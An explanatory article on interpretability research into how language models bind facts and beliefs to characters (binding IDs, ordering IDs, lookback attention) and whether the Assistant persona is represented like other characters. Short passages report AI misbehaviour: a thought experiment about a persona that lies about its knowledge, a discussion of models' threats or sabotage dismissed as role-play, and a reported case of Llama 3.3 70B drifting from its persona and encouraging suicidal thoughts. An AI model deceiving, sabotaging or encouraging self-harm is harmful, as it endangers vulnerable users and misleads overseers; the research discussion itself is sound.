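# How language models attach facts and beliefs to characters, and whether personas are handled the same way

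## What does it take for a language model to keep its characters apart?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Many texts are about several people, each with their own home, possessions, plans and opinions. To continue such a text sensibly, a model has to keep track of what belongs to whom. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside trained models, has partly explained how models do this for characters in short stories. It is less clear whether the same explanation applies to the characters a model speaks as, including the helpful Assistant of a commercial chatbot.

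The simplest case has two characters. A model is told that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) tests a range of models on questions like this. A list of the four key words (Alice, France, Bob, Thailand) isn't enough to answer, because it doesn't show which person goes with which country. Swapping the countries would change the right answer from Bangkok to Paris, but the four words would be the same. Two people and two countries can be paired in two ways, and five of each can be paired in 120.

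Feng and Steinhardt call this the binding problem, a term from psychology for the question of how people see a feature as belonging to one object and not to its neighbour. Alice and Bob are entities, and what the text states about them are attributes. Binding means representing that an attribute belongs to one entity and not to another in the same context. A model solves a task with entities e₀, e₁, … and attributes a₀, a₁, … if, for every k, a question about the k-th entity makes the k-th attribute the likeliest answer. A model that always named the last country would fail this test, because it would get Bob right and Alice wrong. Picking the first country after the name would work here, but it would fail if the text said that Alice and Bob live in France and Thailand respectively.

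### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*. The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and refines that vector through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector at one token and one layer. The residual stream is the running vector that the layers update at each token.

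*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back, so a token's vector at any depth is the sum of its initial vector and everything earlier layers have written. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. In a large model the vector can have tens of thousands of dimensions, and different layers can write to different subspaces (smaller sets of directions). So the vector at "Thailand" has room for both the country and information about whose country it is.

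Attention moves information from one token to another. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query at the current token, and a key and a value at every token it can read from. The dot product of query and key gives a score, a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values to the current token's stream. If x is the stream at the current token and y the stream at an earlier one, the score is (W_Q x)·(W_K y), and the information moved is W_O W_V y. Because the score and the information moved depend on different matrices, a head can find a token by one property and retrieve another, which makes attention useful for binding.

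*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines this process in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a text about visits to Aunt Sally that breaks off just after a second "Aunt", the model continued with "Sally". At the first "Sally", one set of heads matches first names to the titles before them and copies "Aunt" across, so the stream there holds a label meaning roughly "name of an aunt or uncle". At the second "Aunt", other heads match that label and fetch the name. When the researchers removed the label from the keys of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic aunts' names.

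That is not yet binding, since a story with two aunts would give both names the same label. To find Bob's city, a query has to match something present at "Thailand" but not at "France", so it can't rely on the fact that Thailand is a country. A token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the state at "Bob" cannot contain "Thailand", and neither country's state can depend on a question that comes afterwards. The model therefore has to store binding information for both characters before the question arrives. Feng and Steinhardt propose a binding ID, a vector added to an entity and to its attribute that marks them as a pair.

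### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. If a probe recovers Bob's country from the stream at some token, the information is present there, but later layers may not use it. Lincroft and colleagues therefore separate techniques that observe a state from techniques that alter one and measure how the output changes.

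One way to alter a model's internal state is steering, in which researchers add or subtract a direction in the activations while the model writes. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used the difference between a model's activations as its default Assistant and its average activations in many other roles, such as jesters and ghosts. Steering models away from the Assistant made them more likely to identify as someone else. Stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style, which may be due more to the strength of the steering than to what the direction represents.

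An interchange intervention replaces part of a state with the same part from another run, so at least the inserted piece is one the model produced by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list it as another name for activation patching. Feng and Steinhardt's version, with invented names for the second passage, goes like this:

1. Run the model on the passage about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, and save its states at every token.
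2. Run it on a second passage of the same form, say with Carol in Italy and Dan in Japan, and save those states too.
3. Replace the states at "France", in all layers, with the states at "Italy". Keep every other saved state of the first passage as it was, including those after "France".
4. Ask where Alice lives and where Bob lives, and compare the probabilities of the possible answers.

Feng and Steinhardt's results for LLaMA-30b suggest that, in this example, the model would probably answer Rome for Alice and still answer Bangkok for Bob. The states at "France" therefore affect the answer, but they don't contain the whole passage. If they did, the model would answer as though it had read only about Carol and Dan. The transplanted state came from a sentence about Carol, yet the model connected it with Alice, which counts against the simple idea that each attribute stores its owner's name.

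Patching results are easy to over-interpret. A patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts, which Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with the sentence "The Colosseum is in". Patching in states from the same sentence about the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching in states from an Italian translation shows where it handles the language. Copying a state from a working run into a broken one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying from a broken run into a working one tests whether the original state was necessary. A state can pass one test and fail the other. Some models also have backup heads that compensate when researchers disable the usual ones. These can restore around 70% of the lost effect, so a weak result from disabling a part does not prove that the part has no role. Every result also covers only the kind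 of prompt that the researchers used, so a finding from two-sentence stories may not hold for long conversations.

### Facts in the context and facts in the weights

The model needs two facts to work out which city Bob lives in. Only the passage says that he lives in the capital of Thailand. The model learned in training that this capital is Bangkok, which the passage doesn't mention, and stores that fact in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. Feng and Steinhardt point out that the model must therefore bind facts from the context in its activations. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls the two stores activation memory and parametric memory. In a transformer, activation memory consists of the keys and values that the model keeps from earlier tokens.

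The facts stored in a model's weights can conflict with what its prompt says. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts stating, for instance, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often, though model families differed a good deal, and rewording the question could change a single model's result by tens of percentage points. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, inserting 128 tokens of prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93%. In other families the same filler often had the opposite effect. So there seems to be no fixed rule for whether a model follows its context or its weights.

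A persona, meaning a character the model speaks as, draws on both the context and what the model learned in training. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the text that opens every conversation in the company's Claude apps and adds current information to the context, such as which models Anthropic now offers. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its core values that was not in the system prompt, and how Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training. The version that Anthropic later published runs to more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times the length of that model's published system prompt.

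*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that the Assistant also picks up traits from characters in the stories it is trained on, most strongly from characters who, like the Assistant, are helpful and polite. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues trained eleven personas, including a sarcastic one and a malevolent one, into the weights of three small open models. Adversarial prompts dislodged these personas less easily than ones imposed by a system prompt or by steering.

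This limits what binding experiments can establish about a trained persona, because they study facts represented at particular tokens, where researchers can swap the model's internal state and see the answer change. In an ordinary chat, most of what the model learned about Claude's values in training is not represented at any token. The label that opens the Assistant's turn could still act as a marker by prompting recall of those values, much as "Thailand" prompts "Bangkok", but that would be a different mechanism and would need its own evidence.

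### The Assistant as a character

In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah named an idea in *The Persona Selection Model* that, as they acknowledge, others had already discussed. During pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, a language model learns to continue texts by and about all sorts of people. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he is after the same job. A plausible continuation has to fit what each of them wants and what Linda does not know. Chatbots use this ability. The developer formats the user's request as a dialogue between a user and an Assistant, and the model predicts the Assistant's next lines. Post-training then adjusts the model to make those lines more helpful and accurate. According to the persona selection model, the Assistant is still something like a character in a story that the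 language model generates.

Pre-training gives the model a probability distribution over personas. Post-training serves as evidence that updates this distribution, making versions of the Assistant that would have produced the rewarded reply more likely and the rest less likely. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further. One can predict how the chatbot will behave by asking what the Assistant would do. Marks and colleagues cite, among other evidence, a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin replying in German.

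Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains, and they do not claim that a model always stays in character. Evidence about shared circuits bears on this dispute. The researchers argue that models represent traits such as sarcasm in the same way for the Assistant as for people in the training texts. But sharing representations of traits does not settle how a model records that a particular fact belongs to the Assistant. A model could simulate the Assistant as a character and still hold the Assistant's facts quite differently from Linda's.

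### The tagging account

It is tempting to join the two lines of research and suppose that the Assistant is one more tagged character, with the same machinery behind it as behind Alice and Bob. Call this the tagging account. It contains four claims:

1. A model stores facts about characters under a marker for each character.
2. One shared process uses the markers to retrieve the facts, whichever character the question concerns.
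3. The model marks a persona it speaks as, the Assistant included, in the same way as any other character.
4. All the later circuits, meaning the groups of model parts that carry out recall, reasoning and planning, are the same for every persona.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the rest. A model could use markers but have one set of attention heads fetch where people live and another fetch what they believe. It could also mark Alice and Bob, and read their markers through a common process, while representing the Assistant as a setting that affects the whole reply rather than as a marked entity. Lu and colleagues measure a persona by averaging activations over every token of a response, and their results fit such a setting at least as well as they fit a marker on a name. Even if the Assistant is a setting, the same circuits might do arithmetic for every speaker. Or the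 model might mark the Assistant exactly as it marks Bob, while post-training might have tied certain skills to the Assistant alone. The claim about speaking personas does, however, depend on the claim about markers, because without markers it would mean only that models handle personas however they handle characters.

A thought experiment from Marks and colleagues shows why the claim about circuits matters. Suppose a model can simulate one persona whose knowledge runs to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020, and its developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play the first persona as a liar, or it might switch to the second whenever the Olympics come up, and then neither persona would be lying. Even if it switches, it is an open question whether the model still recalls the Olympics internally while the second persona speaks.

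Some people dismiss a model's threats or sabotage as mere role-play. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on which of the model's abilities a persona can use. If every persona can use the model's full recall, reasoning and planning, a model playing a saboteur can sabotage about as competently as the Assistant can help, so calling it a role is little comfort. The dismissal is more reasonable if some personas have only part of those abilities. It is weak in either case when words alone can do the damage. In a simulated conversation with a user in emotional distress, Lu and colleagues recorded Llama 3.3 70B drifting away from the Assistant until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, which requires no skill at planning.

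## How does a model mark which fact belongs to which character?

Feng and Steinhardt proposed the binding ID in October 2023, after a series of interventions on open models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. On their account, such a model works out where Bob lives in four steps:

1. The model gives each pair of entity and attribute an abstract label, which doesn't depend on what the entity or the attribute is. Alice and France get label 0, and Bob and Thailand get label 1.
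2. At "Alice" it stores the name together with label 0, and at "Bob" the name together with label 1.
3. At "France" it stores the country together with label 0, and at "Thailand" the country together with label 1.
4. When a question mentions Bob, it retrieves the country whose label matches Bob's.

Nothing else in these states is supposed to affect the answer. The state at "Thailand" doesn't have to include Bob's name, just as a coat in a cloakroom doesn't need a name tag if its ticket number matches its owner's.

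A network could store such a label in many ways. Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis is that it adds a vector for the label to a vector for the content:

entity representation = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

attribute representation = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) depends only on the entity, f_A(a) only on the attribute, and the two b vectors only on the label k. The state at "Alice" is f_E(Alice) + b_E(0), and the state at "Thailand" is f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1). The two halves of a label, such as b_E(1) and b_A(1), may be different vectors, as long as later layers can match them. "Representation" means the residual stream at the relevant token, in every layer. For entities, it also includes the token right after the name, because Feng and Steinhardt found that both tokens carry the label.

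### Replacing and moving the states

Two predictions follow from the four steps, whether or not the model combines content and label by addition. The first, factorizability, is that each state contains everything that matters about its own entity or attribute and nothing about the others, so researchers can replace the states one at a time. The transplant from Carol's passage, in which "Italy" replaced "France" and Alice's city became Rome, tested this for attributes. Names should work the same way. If Carol's state replaces Alice's, the model should answer a question about Carol's city with Paris. If Carol's and Italy's states both move across, the model should answer Rome, and it should respond as if the passage contained nothing about Alice.

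LLaMA-30b's probabilities followed this pattern. When both parts were replaced, a question about Alice produced roughly equal probabilities for all candidate answers. Carol came first in her own passage, so her state already had label 0 and worked in place of Alice's.

The second prediction is position independence. A model might instead ignore labels and connect each name with the nearest country after it. Feng and Steinhardt tested this using rotary position embeddings, which LLaMA and Pythia models use to track word order. These models don't write a token's position into its residual stream. Each attention head rotates its queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. A query from state x at position m and a key from state y at position n have the score (R_m W_Q x)·(R_n W_K y), where R_m and R_n are the rotations. Changing only R_n makes the head treat the unaltered state y as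 if it were elsewhere in the text.

In this way Feng and Steinhardt moved Alice's and Bob's states towards each other's positions, one token at a time, until the two had swapped. The model's answers hardly changed, although it should have put Alice in Bangkok if position decided who lives where. When they moved the countries instead, the later country became somewhat more likely, whether the question was about Alice or Bob. They treat this as a general bias towards recent tokens, perhaps because rotary embeddings weaken attention over long distances, and correct for it by comparing each answer's log probability with its median over all the questions. This seems fair, since a bias that is the same for both people can't be how the model links one of them to France.

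They also argue, informally, that a model with both properties must be using binding IDs. If only the content and label in each state matter, and moving the states changes nothing, then the answer must depend on which labels match.

### Swapping the markers

The additive form permits a more direct test, which changes the marker and leaves the content alone. The difficulty is that researchers can observe only the sum at "Alice", not its two parts. Subtraction gets round this, because the content cancels:

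[f_E(e) + b_E(1)] − [f_E(e) + b_E(0)] = b_E(1) − b_E(0)

Call this difference Δ_E. Feng and Steinhardt estimated it by taking the second entity's state in one passage, subtracting the first entity's state in another, and averaging over 500 samples. The names vary at random, so their contributions should average out. The same procedure for attributes gives Δ_A. The researchers then added Δ_E to the first person's state and subtracted it from the second's:

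Alice: f_E(Alice) + b_E(0) + Δ_E = f_E(Alice) + b_E(1)

Bob: f_E(Bob) + b_E(1) − Δ_E = f_E(Bob) + b_E(0)

The names are unchanged, but Alice's marker now matches Thailand's and Bob's matches France's, so the model should answer Bangkok for Alice and Paris for Bob. Swapping the countries' markers instead should have the same effect. Swapping both pairs of markers should bring back the original answers, because Alice and France would again share a label, this time label 1.

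The table gives the results for LLaMA-30b, scored against what the original passage says about each person.

| Markers changed | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Countries, using random vectors | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Names, using random vectors | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Both, using random vectors | 0.97 | 1.00 |

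Accuracy near zero means that the model reliably gave the other person's city. If the intervention had only damaged the states, the model would have been guessing and would have been right about half the time. Damage is even less likely to explain the recovery after the double swap, because the researchers had then altered twice as many states. The random vectors had the same length as the real differences, so the effect depends on the direction of those differences.

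Altering the binding also changed answers that required a further step of reasoning. In a harder task for LLaMA-65b, Elizabeth lives in the capital of France and Ryan in the capital of Scotland. The question added that the person living in Edinburgh likes rust and the person living in Paris likes tan, along with two irrelevant cities, and the model had to say what colour Elizabeth likes. It got 73% of questions about the first person right and 79% about the second. Swapping one side's markers cut these figures to between 24% and 28%, roughly as expected if the model reasoned from the swapped facts as reliably as it had from the true ones. Swapping both sides brought accuracy back to 71% and 77%.

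### What kinds of vector work as markers?

The vectors that serve as labels behave more like points in a continuous space than a fixed set of tags. Feng and Steinhardt showed this in LLaMA-13b with passages containing two pairs. They first subtracted the difference vectors from the second pair, so that both pairs had label 0, and accuracy fell to chance. They then added new vectors to each pair, built from weighted sums of differences from passages with three people. When the vectors added to the two pairs were close together, the model was right only about half the time. When they were far apart, the model could tell the pairs apart again, even if neither vector matched any marker it had produced itself. Sums with negative weights also worked.

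An attention head could compute some measure of distance between markers, because its score is a product of two vectors. Feng and Steinhardt speculated that some heads compare markers in this way. Their method couldn't show how, though, because it gave only the differences between two entities' markers or between two attributes' markers. It didn't show how an entity's marker, such as b_E(1), is related to the marker of its attribute, b_A(1).

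Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, looked for that relation in Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. They assumed a matrix H for which b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(k′) is large only when k = k′. To find it, they moved both people's markers to the midpoint between them and did the same with the countries, which reduced the model to chance. They then pushed the first person's state in a direction x and the first country's in a direction y, and pushed the second pair in the opposite directions. The average probability of the right answer after these pushes, F(x, y), starts at 0.5 and rises when x and y match. H is the second derivative ∇ₓ∇ᵧF, and it shows which pairs of directions restore the binding. A few directions from H make up the binding subspace. Swapping two people's components in this subspace swapped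 their facts, even in passages about three people, although H was computed from passages about two.

This let the researchers read bindings out. Separate probes find the names, countries, occupations and foods in a passage, and the method then assigns each attribute to the name with the most similar marker. Each passage gave three facts about each of two people, so the results could show several facts matching one name, which Feng and Steinhardt's single-fact passages could not. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple templates, then had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite the passages as short stories and translate them into Spanish. The probes still came within 10% of the score from prompting the model for the same facts. The result on the stories is the best evidence here that the markers are more than an effect of rigid templates, though each story still had only two people and a known list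 of possible facts.

More recent work supports the guess about attention heads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) recovers two subspaces inside the space where heads compare queries with keys, one for the order in which a text mentions things and one for the identity of the word in the question.

### Do different tasks share the same markers?

If a model had separate markers for homes, foods and colours, it would need some further way to connect everything about Alice. Feng and Steinhardt tested for shared markers by replacing the labels in three-person passages about capitals with difference vectors from other tasks. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33, and random vectors gave 0.31. Vectors from the capitals task itself gave 0.88, which is effectively the ceiling. Vectors from sentences that list both names and then both countries, matched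 by "respectively", gave 0.87, and vectors from a task about favourite foods gave 0.80. Vectors from the shapes task, in which colours take the place of people and the model has to say which shape is green, gave 0.71.

Biographies came out lowest of the five, at 0.47. The task's design may explain this, rather than any difference in how the model marks biographies. Each attribute is typically a whole sentence from which the model must infer an occupation, but the difference vector comes from only one token of it. Still, much of what readers learn about a character in a novel is closer to a biography than to the name of a country, so the clearest results are for the facts least typical of novels.

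Within the two model families, Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model, and the swaps worked better as models grew. They also found that the binding ID account fails on a multiple-choice quiz about film reviews, in which the prompt gives the options before the review. LLaMA-30b could not do this task, so they used tulu-13b, an instruction-tuned model. In one prompt, C stands for "Negative" and A for "Positive", and the other prompt reverses the letters. "Negative" comes first in both prompts, so under the binding ID account its state should hold the same word and the same binding ID. Copying the states at the option words from one prompt to the other should therefore change nothing.

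Copying only the states at the end of the option words and at the space after them switched the model almost completely to the other prompt's lettering, so those states must contain the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding, where one member of the pair stores the other, with no label linking the two. Instruction tuning alone is unlikely to be the cause, since Feng and colleagues found a binding subspace in a later Tulu model. The format of the task may matter more, but one exception isn't enough to show what makes a model use one method or the other.

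Experiments on small networks suggest that the emergence of markers depends more on varied training data than on the transformer's design. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on sequences of five arbitrary tokens: an entity, its attribute, a second entity, its attribute, and then one of the two entities again as the question. Swapping the average marker vectors at the question made the network name the other entity's attribute in 100% of cases. The rate fell to 44% when each token had always been an entity or always an attribute during training, and to 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens. A network without any attention also reached 100%. In ordinary text "Alice" is nearly always a person and "France" nearly always a place, much as in the 44% condition, but the vocabulary is far larger and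 more varied. These small networks can't show which effect is stronger in a model trained on the internet.

### Order of mention

The tests so far show that a marker has the right effects, but not what information it contains. It might be an arbitrary number, or it might mean something like "first" or "second". Feng and Steinhardt's estimate hints that it encodes order, since they calculate Δ_E by subtracting the average state of a first entity from the average state of a second one.

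Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found such an ordering ID. Each of their passages lists the contents of seven boxes, for example coffee in Box Z, then a stone in Box M, then a map in Box H, and ends with a question about what one box contains. They collected the model's state at the box's letter in the question for a thousand passages, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction ordered the boxes by when the text mentioned them, regardless of their letters. Models from the Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia families had a similar direction.

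Moving a state along this direction changes the answer. For a question about Box Z, one step made the model answer "stone" instead of "coffee", and two steps made it answer "map". Steps don't always match boxes one for one, though. The third step gave "map" again, and the fourth skipped the coat in the fourth box and gave the string in the fifth. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range of values along the direction, so a step of fixed size can land in the same range twice or jump over one. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that markers lie in a continuous space, where the model has trouble telling nearby markers apart.

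Boxes that come later in the order also come later in the text, so this direction might really record token position. Dai and colleagues checked this in three ways:

- They put filler phrases of various lengths at the start, which shifts every token but leaves the order alone. The value along the direction had almost no correlation with the length of the filler and a high one with order.
- They repeated an extra statement to push boxes from different places in the order to the same token position. The boxes still lined up by order.
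- They inserted a long run of "ah, ah" after the first pair. If a step along the direction meant a jump of a few tokens, it should now have landed among the interjections. It still led the model to the second object.

Dai and colleagues' finding that the marker records order is compatible with position independence, Feng and Steinhardt's finding that position barely matters, because a name's order among the characters is separate from its position in the text. Alice is the first person in a story whether her name is the third token or the three-hundredth. The experiments also intervene at different moments. The model works out who came first while it processes the passage, and it writes the result into the state at each name. Feng and Steinhardt changed the apparent position of those states afterwards, when the marker was already inside them and moved with them.

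An ordering ID may not be enough for binding. When a passage gives each entity one attribute and lists both in the same order, "second" and "Bob's" pick out the same country, so no swap can show which of the two the model is tracking. Dai and colleagues therefore wrote passages in which the objects and boxes are unrelated, such as one with an apple in view, Box E somewhere else, and a bell and Box F scattered around. The ordering values of the n-th object and the n-th box were nearly as well correlated as before. So the model records order even when the text doesn't link the objects to the boxes, and it presumably needs something more to represent that the apple is *in* the box. They also examined only the model's states in the question, so their results don't show how it encodes order while it processes the passage.

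### Several facts about each person

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026), by the same researchers, examines longer passages. In one example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. A single ordering ID is no longer enough to identify Berlin, because Berlin is the second fact about the second person. In the middle layers of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the researchers found a small subspace with two main directions, one for the person and one for the kind of fact. Plotted on these directions, the attributes form a grid, with the facts about Jose in one row and the places of residence in one column.

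To see whether the model uses the grid, the researchers moved the state at "Berlin" to thousands of points across the plane and asked a question whose answer was Berlin. The model favoured "Berlin" most when the state was in its original cell, and less as it moved away. Disturbing the states within this plane sharply reduced accuracy, but doing so within a random plane had little or no effect. The researchers also phrased questions as analogies, in effect "Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?", so the model had to take the person from one word and the kind of fact from another. Shifting either coordinate at the relevant word moved the answer to the expected neighbouring cell.

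The order in the grid is more abstract than word order. Dai and colleagues shuffled the facts about the second and third people, so that a text might give someone's home before their birthplace. The coordinate for each kind of fact still followed the order in which the passage had introduced the kinds for the first person. Relations with similar meanings also had similar coordinates. A model that only counted mentions would show neither effect, so by this stage the index contains some information about meaning.

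This is the closest these experiments come to a marker for each character, because everything about Jose shares one coordinate. But the grid's position varies slightly from subject to subject. A projection fitted to passages about one subject often recovered the coordinates poorly from passages about another until the researchers shifted the activations by the average difference between the two. They estimated that shift separately for each cell, which makes a good fit easier to get. If the shift is roughly the same for every cell, it would cancel out of Feng and Steinhardt's difference vectors, which would explain why those vectors transferred so well between tasks.

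*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a common finding that models form an ordering marker at entity tokens in the middle layers and later transfer it to the final token, where it helps retrieve the answer. The clearest account of this retrieval comes from attention steps called lookbacks, which researchers traced in stories about what characters believe. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that order is only one of several ways models find the right attribute, and that it becomes less reliable in long lists.

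### Names in short passages

Most of the entities in these experiments are names or boxes in a few template sentences. Each fact is usually one word long and stated once. The facts and names never change, and no character turns out to have lied. GPT-4o-mini wrote even the more natural passages that Dai and colleagues used, and in real documents the researchers could find the grid only where the text resembled their training examples. The markers also aren't specific to people, since boxes and colours get them too. This fits the idea that a model would mark a persona in the same way, but it also means that the experiments don't test anything that might set a persona apart.

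These experiments leave out the speaker altogether. An unnamed narrator supplies every fact, and every question is about a third party. In a chat, the user and the Assistant both call themselves "I", so the model has to link the same word to different facts depending on whose turn it is. None of these experiments swaps a marker between Alice and the "I" of the model's own reply.

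## How does a model work out what each character believes?

A model that binds facts to people can look up where Bob lives. To say what Bob believes, it must also consider what he did and saw. Psychologists call the ability to infer other people's beliefs and intentions theory of mind. Their best-known test of it is a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves the marble to a box. A child passes the test by saying that Sally will look for the marble in the basket.

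Language models pass some tests about characters' beliefs and fail others, and their scores don't show whether they track beliefs or exploit familiar patterns of words. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the models' internal computation in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They found that models track beliefs in simple stories by repeating one kind of attention step, called a lookback. These steps work on ordering IDs, which are internal markers of who or what came first and second.

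### Two people and two containers

Interchange interventions need pairs of stories that differ in one chosen respect, and most existing tests don't allow that. In one story from the BigToM dataset, a gate opens and releases water, causing a flood. If a researcher changes the story so that the gate stays shut, the flood no longer makes sense. Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote a simpler dataset, CausalToM.

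In a typical CausalToM story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must then say what one of them believes is in one of the containers. Carla believes that the cup contains coffee. Bob had nothing to do with the cup, so the right answer for him is "unknown". Some versions add sentences about whether each person can observe the other's actions. The stories draw on lists of 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents, and the researchers can change any of these separately.

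The prompt also explains that characters form a belief only when they perform an action or can observe it, and that the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about the container. The model therefore doesn't have to work out for itself that people know what they have seen. Unlike Sally, no character in these stories holds a false belief. Bob, for example, has no belief about the cup. CausalToM tests whether a model can keep track of who has access to which fact.

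Even this was too hard for most of the 15 models that Prakash and colleagues tried. Only three scored above 80% both with and without the sentences about observation. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the main subject of the study, scored 92% with them and 95% without, while the 8-billion-parameter model from the same series scored 9% and 35%. Each intervention experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results describe how a capable model succeeds but don't explain much about why it sometimes fails or what weaker models do.

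### Source, pointer, address and payload

A lookback starts with a piece of reference information at an early token, which Prakash and colleagues call the source. In the restaurant story, one source is the ordering ID at "Carla", which marks her as the second character. Attention copies the source to two later tokens:

- One copy, the address, goes to a token that also holds something the model may need later. That something is the payload.
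- The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model will need the payload.

At that later token, an attention head makes its query from the pointer. The query matches the key made from the address, because the pointer and the address are copies from the same source, and the head then copies the payload to the later token. The pointer and the address don't have to be identical, as long as the head's query and key matrices turn them into a match. The terms come from programming, where a pointer holds the location of a value rather than the value itself.

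A plausible reason for a model to learn this roundabout method is that the question comes after the story, and even two people and two containers allow four questions. Prakash and colleagues suggest that leaving labelled information at certain tokens and fetching it when needed is more efficient than working out every possible answer in advance.

The circuit that recalled Aunt Sally's name in Claude 3.5 Haiku was simpler than a lookback, because the repeated word "Aunt" supplied the query. In a lookback, the model also has to copy the reference information to the token where it forms the query, which may have little meaning of its own, as a colon does.

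### A toy calculation

A example with small numbers can illustrate how the model selects the matching address. Suppose an ordering ID is −1 for the first character or container and 1 for the second, and a marker has two dimensions, one for the character and one for the container. Bob and the bottle both come first, so the address at "beer" is (−1, −1). Carla and the cup both come second, so the address at "coffee" is (1, 1).

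A question about Carla and the cup produces the pointer (1, 1). Leaving out the query and key matrices, the attention scores are the dot products:

score at "coffee" = (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 2

score at "beer" = (1 × −1) + (1 × −1) = −2

Softmax turns these into weights. The weight on "coffee" is e² / (e² + e⁻²), or about 0.98, which leaves 0.02 for "beer". The same sum for other questions gives:

| Question about | Pointer | Score at "beer" | Score at "coffee" | Weight on "coffee" |
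|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla and the cup | (1, 1) | −2 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Bob and the bottle | (−1, −1) | 2 | −2 | 0.02 |
| Bob and the cup | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

According to Prakash and colleagues, the head at this stage fetches the drink's ordering ID, not yet the word "coffee". If we write this ID as (1, 0) for the first drink and (0, 1) for the second, the head fetches 0.02 × (1, 0) + 0.98 × (0, 1) = (0.02, 0.98), which amounts to "the second drink".

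That result is the pointer for another lookback, which compares it with the ordering IDs at the two drinks. The scores are 0.02 for "beer" and 0.98 for "coffee", which on their own would give "coffee" a weight of only 0.72. But a head's matrices can also scale up the scores. If the matrices multiply the scores by five, the weight on "coffee" rises to 0.99. The payload this time is the word itself.

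The last row of the table shows a gap in the account. Bob matches one drink and the cup matches the other, so the scores tie, and the right answer is "unknown". But attention weights always sum to one, so a head always retrieves something, and in the toy case it would retrieve an even mixture of both drinks. The pseudocode that Prakash and colleagues give for their hypothesis returns a drink when the character and the container both match, but it has no branch for when they don't. The model must handle this case somehow, because it correctly answers "unknown". A failed match doesn't lead to "unknown" by itself, either. *Mixing Mechanisms* reports that when pointers to words absent from the prompt were inserted into a different model, that model fell back on a noisy guess based on position.

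### One question, layer by layer

Llama-3-70B-Instruct has 80 layers. Suppose it has read the restaurant story and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model has to produce the drink at that final colon. Prakash and colleagues' experiments suggest this sequence:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the story's "Carla" and "cup" hold ordering IDs that mark them as the second character and the second container.
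2. In layers 33 to 38, "coffee" holds copies of both IDs as its address. Beside them is its own ordering ID, which marks it as the second drink.
3. By layer 34, other copies of Carla's and the cup's IDs have travelled through the words "Carla" and "cup" in the question to the final colon. There they act as pointers. They match the address at "coffee", and attention fetches the ID for the second drink. This is the binding lookback.
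4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the colon holds the ID for the second drink but not the word "coffee".
5. Between layers 52 and 56, that ID acts as a pointer in its turn. It matches the same ID at "coffee", and attention fetches the word. This is the answer lookback.

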